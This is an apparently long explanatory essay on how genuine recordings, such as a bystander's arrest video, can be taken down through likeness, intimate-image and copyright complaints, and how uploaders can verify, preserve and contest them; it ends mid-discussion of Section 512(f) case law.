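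Powerful people already call genuine recordings fake. In September 2025 President Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper White House window was probably AI-generated, although a White House official had already explained that it showed a contractor at work. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when people see more convincing fakes, which make it easier to deny something real.

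*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on politicians who falsely dismiss a scandal as fake. The excuse helped them keep support when people had only read about the scandal, but did little against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so it may work better now. Getting a video removed is also easier than swaying public opinion, because the request only has to persuade one reviewer, and then nobody else can watch the video and decide whether it is real.

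### Likeness requests on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection searches for faces much as Content ID searches for songs. To enrol, a person supplies a government ID and a short selfie video, and verification can take five days. The software then scans each new upload once and puts possible matches in a review queue. YouTube says the person can respond to each match by filing a likeness request, filing a copyright request, or archiving the match and leaving the video online. A likeness request goes through YouTube's privacy complaint process, so the uploader has no right to send a copyright counter-notice.

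YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to its own creators. In March 2026 it opened the tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported in May that almost any user over 18 would get access within weeks. A police officer who appears in other people's videos can therefore probably enrol.

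YouTube says on its help page that the queue may contain videos showing a person's real, unaltered face, such as clips from a creator's own videos on other channels, and that such footage "can't be removed under our privacy policies". PPC Land found the same wording after the May expansion (*YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*). If the officer enrols before the bystander uploads the arrest video, the video could appear in his queue alongside any deepfakes of him.

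The rule against removing real footage helps the bystander only if someone at YouTube recognises the video as real. An operations team reviews the requests, and its members may see a still from the selfie video to help them find the complainant in the footage. YouTube's privacy guidelines list what they then consider:

- whether the content is altered or synthetic, and whether the uploader disclosed this
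- whether it is realistic and the person is uniquely identifiable
- whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest
- whether it shows a well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as crime or violence

YouTube does not publish how its reviewers decide whether a video is fake, what evidence an uploader may submit or how often the reviewers are wrong. This omission is serious because a fake video of a named officer beating a driver is among the most harmful fakes, while a genuine one is among the recordings the public most needs to see. The other factors YouTube considers can be identical in both cases.

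YouTube's identity check, which the company describes as a guard against abuse, stops strangers from filing in someone else's name. But the officer in the arrest video would pass it because the face is his, and he has the strongest motive to lie about whether the video is real.

An officer filmed making an arrest could also complain without claiming the video is fake. YouTube's general privacy guidelines let people report a video that shows their image without permission, and YouTube then weighs newsworthiness and public interest. A complaint from an officer on duty in a public street should fail that test. YouTube may also give the uploader time to trim or blur the video before it decides. Blurring makes sense for a passer-by's face, but blurring the officer's face would remove the evidence of who made the arrest.

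Little evidence shows how people use the tool. In March, before officials joined, YouTube told reporters that creators had asked to remove relatively few of the videos it found, and an executive called most of them "fairly benign". Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* reports that the company would not name the members of the pilot or say whether Trump was one. No published case appears to show an official using a likeness request against a genuine recording, but outsiders could easily miss one because the members are unnamed.

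### Why intimate images have a 48-hour deadline

People whose intimate pictures circulate without consent have a strong case for fast removal. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, which is highly critical of the Take It Down Act, still says the law's removal duty could do a lot of good. Its author, who has studied "nudify" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, describes victims who fear that every search for their name will bring up the pictures. That fear affects their jobs, studies and relationships, whether the images are real or fake.

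Voluntary policies often failed people depicted in nonconsensual intimate images. Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported half for copyright infringement and half as nonconsensual nudity under X's own rules. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks. The sample is small and covers one platform, but the large difference supports the view that platforms act faster when the law penalizes delay.

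Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person shown in an intimate image, or someone authorised to act for them, can ask a platform in writing to remove it. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable.

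The duty has applied since 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces it, with a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). On 20 May, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen companies that it did not name. If a platform refuses 100 doubtful requests and two turn out to be valid, it could owe up to $106,176. If it grants all 100, it removes 98 images that it had no duty to remove and owes nothing under the Act.

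### What the statute leaves out

EFF objects that the Act has no protection against frivolous or bad-faith requests, and Techdirt adds that it requires no appeal or restoration. The text of the statute confirms both points. Its removal section has no counter-notice process and doesn't require the platform to tell the uploader that the image was removed. It sets no penalty for a false request and, unlike the copyright statute, doesn't require the sender to swear to anything under penalty of perjury.

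The Act uses one definition of an intimate image throughout, borrowed from a 2022 law, which covers exposed private parts and sexual conduct. EFF therefore goes too far when it says that the duty to remove images could reach any image with intimate or sexual content. A video of a clothed driver under arrest falls outside the definition, so a request to remove it is invalid, however urgent the wording. The Act shields platforms only for good-faith removals based on facts that make unlawful publication "apparent". A platform that removes a video with no nudity may fall outside the shield, although other American law would probably still protect it from the uploader.

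EFF is right that the removal duty is broader than the crime. Publishing a real intimate image of an adult is a crime under the Act only if, among other conditions, the image "is not a matter of public concern". The removal section has no such condition. The photographs of American soldiers abusing naked detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq were plainly a matter of public concern, so the Act would not make it a crime for a newspaper to publish them. But if someone posted an uncensored one on a social network today and a prisoner whose face is visible asked for its removal, the network would have to remove it.

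The prisoner deserves the right to request removal. But people could abuse that right by falsely claiming to be him or to act for him, and the guards may be able to abuse it too. The Act lets an "identifiable individual" who appears in the image make a request, which could include a clothed guard. However, the request must identify the intimate image "of" that individual, so the better reading is that only the exposed person can ask.

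A reviewer can do a good deal within 48 hours. The first step is to look at the recording and check that it is intimate at all. The next is to write to the contact address and ask the sender to confirm the request, and to compare the person's face with the recording. Anyone who claims to act for somebody else should have to show some authority. If the request holds up, the platform can remove the recording, tell the uploader why, and invite a new version that blurs the exposed body. A properly blurred video no longer meets the definition, and it is no longer an identical copy, so the arrest would stay in public view. (If the exposed person is a child, much stricter criminal laws govern what the platform may keep and report.)

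No documented case has yet emerged of someone using the Act to hide a genuine recording of misconduct. Techdirt points out that Trump has said he would use it against unflattering speech about himself, but that promise is weak evidence of what platforms will do. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence too, because an uploader may not learn why a video disappeared, and Techdirt says only the platforms can know how much abuse there is. It asks them to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject, and how many removals they later reverse. The number of reversals would be useful only from platforms that offer an appeal, because the others reverse almost nothing.

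### India's two-hour rule and the NO FAKES Act

India allows far less time. Its amended Information Technology Rules, in force since February 2026, give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. When a person complains about an intimate image of themselves, or about an impersonation such as a doctored picture, platforms have two hours, down from 24. An official could therefore trigger the two-hour limit by claiming that a genuine recording of themselves is doctored. In that time, a reviewer might watch the video and search for earlier copies, but would have little time to wait for the uploader to send the original file.

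No US federal law requires the removal of deepfakes that aren't intimate. The NO FAKES Act would create that duty by giving everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their own face and voice. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, citing free speech and the risk to satire. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would help against scams. The Senate can still pass the bill by an ordinary vote, and the House would also have to pass it.

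On paper, the bill protects authentic recordings well. The version that the U.S. Congress printed on 24 June defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated representation that either shows a person who did not actually appear or materially alters the fundamental character of what that person did. The arrest video does neither. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and senders who fail to consider in good faith whether the material is a replica would be treated as knowingly making a false claim. That second rule is much stricter on senders than current copyright law.

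The procedure is much less favourable to the bystander. A platform that wants to keep its protection must remove the video as soon as is feasible, before anyone has tested the claim. Video-sharing sites must also remove later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint, so one false notice could keep other people from posting the same genuine footage. To file a counter-notice, the uploader must meet much the same requirements as for a copyright one and also sign in front of a notary. The bill doesn't require the platform to restore the video, and a platform that "opts" to do so must wait at least 14 days. This is weaker than Donaldson's summary, which says the content returns if nobody sues within 14 days.

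### Checking whether a recording is authentic

The definition in the NO FAKES Act helps only a reviewer who can tell what is real. The reviewer does better to ask where the file came from and what other recordings of the event exist than to look closely at the picture. Close inspection was more useful when deepfakes showed odd hands or strange blinking. Current generators make few such mistakes, while cheap phones and heavy compression make plenty of genuine video look strange.

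The uploader's original file is usually the quickest evidence to get. A phone normally records the time, the device and sometimes the location with the video, and the uploader may have other photographs from around the same time. The recorded time and place can be edited, so they support the uploader's account but don't prove it. A long, continuous take that fits the rest of the phone's contents is much harder to fake. As in a copyright dispute, a missing original is only a reason to investigate further.

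Some cameras and apps now add signed provenance data. Under the leading standard, C2PA, marketed as Content Credentials, the device computes a checksum of the recording and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Software can later verify who issued the key and whether the file has changed since the signing. Editing programs can add signed entries, so a reviewer may see that someone cropped the video and when. A valid signature on an arrest video is strong evidence against the claim that AI made it. It isn't conclusive, because someone could film a fake playing on a good screen, and devices have flaws. Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras in September 2025 after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

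Missing provenance data doesn't prove that a recording is fake, because most genuine recordings have none. Many phones don't add it, and older ones never will. Messaging apps and social networks often remove it when they compress a file. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. A witness may also remove the data on purpose, because data that identifies the device can help the police find its owner.

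Missing provenance data is weak evidence that a video is fake. Suppose that 95% of genuine recordings and 99% of fakes arrive without it, and that a reviewer initially considers a video equally likely to be genuine or fake. Learning that the data is missing raises the chance that the video is fake from 50% to about 51%. A platform that treated videos without provenance data as suspect would mostly penalize people with old phones.

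Other recordings of the same event are often the best evidence. If two bystanders who don't know each other filmed the arrest from opposite pavements, the same bus should pass at the same moment in both videos, and the officer's movements should match from each side. A forger can now generate several angles, but has to keep every detail consistent and also plant the clips in unconnected accounts. The complainant may have the best footage, since many police officers wear body cameras. An officer who says an arrest never happened could point to the recording, or at least to a duty log that places him elsewhere, and a reviewer should ask for this evidence. A refusal doesn't show the officer is lying, because the footage may belong to his department, but a denial without evidence deserves less weight than one with it.

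Reviewers can check a recording's location by comparing shop signs, kerbs and rooflines with street-level photographs, and can estimate the time of day from the length of the shadows. The journalists who documented the killings in El Fasher similarly matched soldiers' videos with satellite images. A match shows that the place is real, which helps rebut a claim that the whole scene is invented. It doesn't show that the event took place, because a forger can start from a photograph of the street. Temporary details, such as a skip that stood outside one house for a week, are stronger evidence. A mismatch often reveals that a genuine recording has a false caption.

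Detection software is the only one of these checks that works in seconds, so platforms with two-hour or 48-hour deadlines will want to rely on it. But in tests it has been inaccurate on the kind of material people dispute. Chandra and colleagues, in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), collected fake and genuine media that had circulated in 2024. Compared with older test sets, the scores of openly available detectors dropped by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial products did better, but the best judged only about 78% of the videos correctly, against an estimated 90% for human forensic analysts. Both detectors and generators have since improved, so accuracy today may be higher or lower.

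A detector that is right 78% of the time can still flag more genuine videos than fakes when most of the reported videos are genuine. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 videos reported as deepfakes are fake, and the detector is wrong equally often on both kinds. It would flag 78 of the fakes and 198 of the 900 genuine videos, so 72% of the flagged videos would be genuine. The share of fakes among likeness requests isn't public, and it could be far higher than one in ten. But it is probably lowest where it matters most, among complaints from people embarrassed by a genuine video. A detector's score can help decide which videos a person should review first, but the score alone is a bad reason to remove a video.

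Reviewers will sometimes remain unsure whether a recording is real after these checks. For an intimate image, this doesn't matter, because the American removal duty covers both real and fake images. If an officer disputes a video of an arrest, the platform can leave it up with a note about the dispute and ask both sides for evidence. That would be too lenient for a fake confession posted the night before an election, because the harm comes within hours and a correction arrives too late. The platform could then stop recommending the video for a day while someone checks it, but still let anyone with the link watch it.

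## Contesting a removal and preserving the recording

If a platform takes the arrest video down, the bystander's options depend on why it did so. In every case, the first step is to save the original file, because the platform may delete its copy during the dispute. The bystander can then find out the platform's reason, use its dispute or appeal procedure, and turn to an outside body or a court if that fails.

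### Saving the original

The bystander should copy the video off the phone unchanged, by cable or through a storage service that doesn't compress it. A copy downloaded from YouTube later is a poor substitute, because YouTube converts every upload to its own formats and the converted file lacks the time and place that the phone recorded.

The next step is to calculate a hash of the file. A free program can do this with SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 64-character string from the whole file. Any change to the file, even trimming half a second, gives a completely different string. Platforms also use the word "hash" for the fingerprints in their image banks, but many of those still match after small changes, such as a new file format.

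Anyone can calculate a hash at any time, so it can prove a date only once somebody else holds a dated record of it. The bystander could email the hash to a lawyer on the evening of the arrest, or post it publicly without revealing what the video shows. If the file still produces the same hash a year later, it existed that evening and nobody has altered it since. This would help against a claimant who backdates a copy to the hours between the arrest and the upload, but it wouldn't show that the scene was real, because a forger can also hash a fake.

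Someone else should also hold a copy, because a platform can block access to recordings stored there. YouTube blocked the channel that held the only complete collection of videos by Atajurt, a group that films relatives of people missing in Xinjiang.

### Finding the ground of removal

Platforms normally name a ground in the message they send about a removal. The uploader should save that message together with the video's address, title and upload date, because the page may soon stop showing them and a counter-notice must link to the removed video. The ground determines the first step and the risk:

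| Ground | First step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claim | Dispute it, or appeal at once if it blocks the video | A strike, if the claimant responds with a valid removal request |
| Copyright removal request | Send a counter-notice | The claimant learns the uploader's name and address, and may sue |
| Content rule, such as graphic violence | Use the platform's own appeal | Any strike stays if the appeal fails |
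| Likeness request on YouTube | Dispute it in YouTube Studio | The video stays blocked |
| Intimate image | Write to the platform, or post a blurred version | American law guarantees no appeal |

According to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, uploaders can dispute a likeness claim on four grounds, and a block resulting from such a claim brings no strike. A bystander whom an officer falsely accuses of posting a deepfake therefore risks little by disputing the claim.

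Sometimes a platform's stated reason for a removal isn't the real one. When YouTube closed the channel of the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq on 3 October 2025, it told the group that its content violated the site's guidelines. Mazurov and Valdez report that YouTube later confirmed it had acted because of American sanctions. Defending each video on appeal would have been a waste of effort. If the removal notice is vague, the uploader should ask which rule the platform applied and to which part of the video, and keep the reply.

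### From dispute to counter-notice

The longest route begins with a Content ID claim. Once the uploader disputes it, the claimant has 30 days to respond. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant can release the claim, reinstate it, send a copyright removal request or let the claim expire by not responding.

If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to either drop the claim or send a formal removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a strike. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, which gives the claimant ten business days to take legal action.

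On YouTube, the claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal. The company says this is because it can't determine who owns a work or whether an exception such as fair use applies. A record label that blocks a video of an arrest therefore also decides whether the block was justified, and it can reject the uploader's initial dispute without taking legal action.

The waiting times add up as follows, in calendar days:

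| Step | Longest route | Route without the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 | 0 |
| Appeal | 7 | 7 |
| Counter-notice (10 to 14 business days) | 14 to 20 | 14 to 20 |
| Total | 51 to 57 | 21 to 27 |

These totals assume that the uploader responds to every message on the day it arrives and that YouTube forwards the counter-notice at once. Public holidays can add a day or two. A claimant who rejects an appeal can also schedule the removal for a week later, which stretches the longest route to 64 days. That route was longer before September 2022 because claimants then had 30 days to answer an appeal.

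A reporter was asking about the Alameda video two days after the sergeant played "Blank Space". If the label had blocked it and contested every step, the video would have returned seven or eight weeks later, and few news stories last that long.

An election campaign has a fixed end, so a video can be restored too late to matter. For the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, if a claimant had blocked a campaign video after 13 September and used all the time allowed, the longest route could not have restored it by election day. On the route that skips the dispute, the cut-off would have been 13 October. The volunteers of Channel 781 lost their account only days before a local vote, too late for either route to restore it in time.

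An uploader can skip the dispute by choosing "Escalate to appeal", which is available only for claims that block a video, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. Some uploaders have to complete a one-time verification before they can appeal, so anyone who regularly films the police would benefit from doing this in advance. Skipping the dispute also exposes the uploader to the risk of a strike sooner. If a dispute is rejected, the video usually stays blocked and the uploader can stop there, but if an appeal is rejected, the claimant can send a removal request.

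Some uploaders can avoid the procedure by editing the song out, if that leaves the speech intact, or by persuading the claimant to withdraw. If the claim comes from a television station that broadcast the bystander's clip, the bystander should ask the station to cut the clip from its reference file as well as release the claim. According to YouTube's copyright transparency report, removing a segment from a reference file releases every claim based on that segment, so other people's copies would come back too.

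Publicity has often worked faster than any formal step. According to Novaknown, the company that claimed Samantha Shokin's folk song ignored her and relented only after a reporter got involved. Atajurt got its channel back after Reuters asked about it. These cases are known because reporters covered them, and someone who uploads an ordinary arrest video may not find a reporter to do the same.

The counter-notice needs the most careful writing, because YouTube checks each one before forwarding it to the claimant. Of the counter-notices against removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21% and rejected 76%. It rejects those that lack required details or don't explain the uploader's right to use the material, and gives the example of an uploader who wrote "I gave credit to the copyright owner". The bystander could instead write:

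- that they filmed the video themselves, with the date and place
- that the song was playing at the scene and they did not add it
- that the video documents an arrest, and nobody would watch it as a substitute for the song

An uploader whose counter notification is rejected can submit another, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*. But the claimant's ten business days to respond start only once YouTube has forwarded a valid one, so a careless first attempt keeps the video offline longer.

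### How far uploaders get

Uploaders rarely contest Content ID claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports YouTube's figures, which show that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51% of the total. They won 67.42% of those disputes. Those who lost a dispute and appealed won 75% of the time.

Only 10,698 cases reached the stage at which the claimant had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of them, at most about 100, led to a lawsuit. Uploaders were more willing to contest removals that began with YouTube's public web form, filing a little over 267,000 counter-notices against 9.9% of them.

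YouTube counts a dispute as won by the uploader if the claimant either releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days, and its published totals don't separate the two. A company with a million claims may find it cheaper to let some disputes lapse than to read them, so the win rate is poor evidence of how many claims were wrong. The video comes back in either case, but it stays offline for a month if the claimant doesn't respond, and can return the same day if the claimant reads the dispute and releases the claim.

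YouTube's report on claims from July to December 2023 shows where people stopped:

| Stage | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders left 99.6% unchallenged |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | Uploaders won 66% |
| Lost disputes | 1,405,147 | Uploaders did not appeal 94% |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute | 179,008 | Uploaders won 54% |
| Lost appeals | 81,833 | Uploaders cancelled the appeal or deleted the video in 84% |
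| Removals after a lost appeal | 13,486 | Uploaders sent no counter-notice in 78% |

Uploaders lost about 1.3 million disputes without appealing, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Some of these uploaders surely had no case. Those who did appeal probably had stronger cases, so the others would have won less often. But unless their cases were far weaker, many thousands gave up videos they could have recovered.

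### Why people with a good case give up

Creators often say they are afraid of strikes. In 2021 EFF described creators who urged colleagues to dispute matches on material they had every right to use, but the colleagues were too frightened of losing their channels. One music reviewer accepted every claim because fighting would have taken months, and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos. Creators also told EFF that YouTube took much longer than the 30 days it promised. EFF, a critic of Content ID, collected these anecdotes before the appeal was shortened, but they help explain why people don't pursue disputes they might win.

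YouTube's figures suggest that the fear is exaggerated, at least for a first dispute. Uploaders contested about 4.27 million claims from the second half of 2023, including claims they appealed without disputing first. Only 13,486 of these, about three in a thousand, ended in a removal after a lost appeal. A claimant can also respond to the first dispute with a removal request, though YouTube says this is very rare. The risk is greater for uploaders who persist, since 16% of lost appeals led to a removal. Many of the other uploaders who lost an appeal avoided a removal only by backing down.

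How much a strike matters also depends on who receives it. A bystander with one video on the channel has little to lose by contesting the removal. For a newsroom with ten years of footage on YouTube, a strike is one of the three that would remove all of it, so the newsroom may reasonably abandon one clip to protect the rest. This gives an advantage to a strategic complainant, who has no channel at stake.

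A counter-notice also gives the claimant the bystander's name and address, so someone who sent the false notice only to find out who filmed the arrest can learn this without going to court.

A lawyer or another authorised representative can file the counter-notice for the uploader, which YouTube recommends for people worried about their personal details. YouTube also accepts counter-notices from organisations that the EU's Digital Services Act allows to act for users, which could spare a European bystander the cost of a lawyer. In either case, the claimant can still ask an American court to order YouTube to identify the uploader.

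A bystander who lives in the United States has to accept the jurisdiction of the federal court for their home district. Anyone else must accept the federal court for the district where YouTube is located, in California. Monitori, the Georgian investigative outlet, would therefore have had to agree to be sued there over a complaint that a stranger had sold for a few thousand dollars. The lawsuit would almost certainly never have come, but a small outlet that can't afford an American lawyer may not want to sign a form that accepts the possibility.

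People rarely appeal removals, even when appealing is free and doesn't require them to reveal an address. Human Rights Watch reports that users appealed 479,700 of the 25.5 million posts Facebook removed for graphic violence in the first quarter of 2020, or under 2%. Facebook restored 119,500 of those, about a quarter. Of the posts it had removed as terrorist propaganda, Facebook restored 199,200 without an appeal and 22,900 after one. Most removed posts probably did break the rules, which explains much of the low appeal rate, but Facebook's corrections show that many users whose posts were wrongly removed didn't appeal either. A platform that finds a mistake should therefore restore every affected post, whether or not the uploader appealed.

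### Outside review in the European Union

Platforms could become more careful if users were able to take disputes to an outside body. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this idea in a laboratory in 2018 and 2019, using a game that imitated content moderation. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that platforms' decisions in the experiment became more accurate when users had this option. The body's decision was binding. The user paid a significant fee to complain, and the platform refunded the fee and paid the body only if the complaint succeeded.

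The Digital Services Act created such bodies, but without either condition. Their decisions don't bind platforms, and all eleven certified bodies are free to users because the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. The law lets the bodies charge users a small fee, but users choose which body hears their case and have little reason to pick one that charges. Hungary's body used to charge about €10 and dropped the fee in March 2026. The laboratory result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence about the real system.

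These bodies have high reversal rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. Many of those cases concerned posts that users wanted removed. In nearly 600 disputes over removed posts, it sided with the uploader 52% of the time. It reversed 40 of 70 removals under the three rules most likely to affect footage of war or police violence (graphic content, violence and crime, and dangerous organisations), though 70 cases are too few for more than a rough estimate.

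Later results are higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a rate of 74% for October 2025 to September 2026, again for all kinds of dispute. User Rights, a German body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1% of the cases in which it carried out a substantive legal review in 2025, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. (Two of the authors work for User Rights.)

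Platforms reverse a smaller share of decisions on internal appeal than outside bodies do. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites a European Commission figure that about 30% of 165 million internal appeals led to a reversal. Outside bodies probably see stronger cases, because only determined users get that far, so the gap doesn't prove that platforms judge themselves leniently.

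Sullivan and colleagues argue that making complaints free increases their number but lowers their quality. They work with a group of platforms, which have to pay for every dispute, but their concern is reasonable. But if free access mainly attracted hopeless complaints, dispute bodies would side with platforms far more often than they do. A sceptic could reply that bodies competing for users have a reason to please them. Publishing anonymised decisions, as User Rights does, lets outsiders check whether this happens.

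Reviewers often can't see the removed video, which is the greater problem for someone contesting its removal. Between April 2025 and March 2026, platforms failed to supply the content in 72% of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided. In those cases, the centre ruled for the user by default, without judging the post. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that in its first months the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data. A year later, the centre had asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

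YouTube's objection has some merit, since a removed video may show other people who never agreed to a review. One solution would be for the uploader to supply the file, so that the platform would only need to confirm that the file's hash matched that of the original upload. Platforms would have to calculate the hash of every file on arrival and keep it after deleting the video, which would take almost no storage. Uploaders who had lost the original file could not use this method, so platforms would still have to supply some videos themselves.

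A favourable decision also doesn't guarantee that the video will return. According to Eder and colleagues, User Rights found that its recommendation matched the platform's final action in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. The high reversal rates therefore do little to help someone whose video Instagram has removed.

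Outside bodies are also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, longer than YouTube's whole copyright procedure. It doesn't accept copyright disputes, so a bystander could challenge a removal for graphic violence there but not a claim over a song. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, identified the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions as two of five problem areas, and recommends closer cooperation and more transparency. An uploader who loses, or who wins a decision that the platform ignores, can still go to court, and a well-reasoned decision may help a lawyer judge whether that is worthwhile.

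### What platforms keep

An uploader who has lost the original may depend on the platform's copy, and platforms have said little publicly about how long they keep removed content. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that the law limited how long it could hold such content and that the limit varied with the type of abuse. It said it would preserve content for 90 days after a valid request while it waited for formal legal papers. Human Rights Watch knew of cases in which Facebook had kept posts much longer, and of one in which YouTube restored content two years after removing it. A platform may therefore still have an old recording, but an uploader can't rely on that.

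A 90-day minimum for keeping removed videos is too short for appeals. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes up to six months after a removal and can take three months to decide, so a platform would have to keep the video for at least nine months to be sure that the reviewers could see it. An EU rule that became law in 2021 makes platforms keep removed terrorist content for six months. It doesn't cover other content, and six months would be too short for a dispute that the uploader filed just before the deadline.

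Even if the platform still has the recording, it may refuse to hand it over. Police can usually compel it to do so with a warrant or court order, but international investigators, journalists and human rights groups generally can't. In the bystander's case, the police therefore have the easiest access to the video, even though it embarrasses them. Companies have told some groups that sharing removed content with anyone would be illegal. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given removed material to independent researchers without putting it back online.

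Human Rights Watch suggests drawing on how American platforms handle images of child sexual abuse. The platforms must remove and preserve the images, and send a copy with details such as author, date and location to a non-profit centre, which alerts the police and may hold the material indefinitely. A similar archive for evidence of war crimes would need different rules on access, because the people in the footage may be in danger and the police may be the suspects. An independent organisation could hold the files and consider each request from a court, an investigator or a journalist separately.

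Independent archives already do part of this work without any special legal right. Syrian Archive, which belongs to the Berlin organisation Mnemonic, copies footage while it is still public. It could count 361,061 missing YouTube videos only because it had saved copies of them. But archives can't copy videos that disappear before they see them. In the BBC's test, Instagram removed three of Ihor Zakharenko's videos within a minute, so even a script that checked his account every hour would have missed them. Witnesses who expect a removal should send their recordings directly to an archive before or when they post them, and ask who will have access.

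The closure of three Palestinian channels in October 2025 shows what can be lost without such copies. Mazurov and Valdez counted more than 700 missing videos, including testimony from people who said Israeli forces had tortured them. They don't mention automatic moderation, and YouTube told them only that it had acted on the sanctions after a review. Software may have matched the channels to a sanctions list, but YouTube's stated reason didn't depend on what any video showed.

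Some of the videos survive on the Wayback Machine, Facebook or Vimeo, and those on other groups' YouTube channels stayed up. Nobody has a complete index of the deleted videos, and many seem to exist nowhere else online. The groups fear that American companies will delete the remaining copies, and Al-Haq is looking for hosts outside the United States. Saving a list of titles, dates and hashes alongside the files would have shown which recordings were missing and let researchers verify unaltered copies downloaded from the groups' own archives.

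## Penalising false claims

A false takedown notice can keep a bystander's video of an arrest offline for weeks, even if the platform later restores it. American law does not automatically penalise the sender for this. The platform is not liable to the bystander if it followed the statutory steps, so the bystander can only sue the sender.

### What the bystander has to prove

The suit would rest on Section 512(f) of the copyright statute. The text on govinfo makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes liable for the resulting damages, including legal costs. The same rule applies to an uploader who lies in a counter-notice. To win, the bystander has to prove that:

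- the notice contained a false statement about infringement
- the sender knew it was false
- the statement was important enough to affect YouTube's decision, and YouTube relied on it
- the removal caused harm

Section 512(f) covers only copyright notices and counter-notices. Someone who falsely reports a video for graphic violence doesn't risk a suit under it, and neither does someone who abuses the Take It Down Act, which has no penalty of its own for false requests. A Content ID claim probably falls outside Section 512(f) too, unless the claimant goes on to send a formal removal request.

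Most suits fail because the plaintiff cannot show that the sender knowingly made a false statement. A notice declares only a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, so a sender who sincerely holds that belief has made a true declaration even if the belief is mistaken.

### Diebold and the dancing toddler

Early in 2003 someone obtained thousands of internal emails from Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, including some that discussed security flaws. Two students at Swarthmore College put the emails on their websites, and Diebold sent copyright notices to the college and to other internet providers. Swarthmore made the students remove the emails. Online Policy Group, a non-profit provider, refused to remove a link to them and sued Diebold together with the students. The case closely resembles a dispute over an embarrassing recording, because the emails were authentic and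 Diebold had no plans to sell them.

Stanford CIS's *For the First Time, a Federal Court Finds Misuse of the DMCA's* (2004) describes the ruling. Stanford's law clinic and EFF represented the plaintiffs. The judge found that publishing at least part of the archive was fair use and that Diebold had sent its letters to suppress speech. He held that a sender acts "knowingly" if it should have known the truth by taking reasonable care, and that Diebold was therefore liable. EFF's *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling* quotes his finding that "no reasonable copyright holder could have believed" that copyright protected the emails about technical problems. Diebold then agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees. EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages* calls Diebold the first company held liable under Section 512(f).

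The reasonable-care test did not last, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in another case, also in 2004, that senders are liable only if they actually know their claim is false. It applied that rule in the case of Stephanie Lenz, who had posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song.

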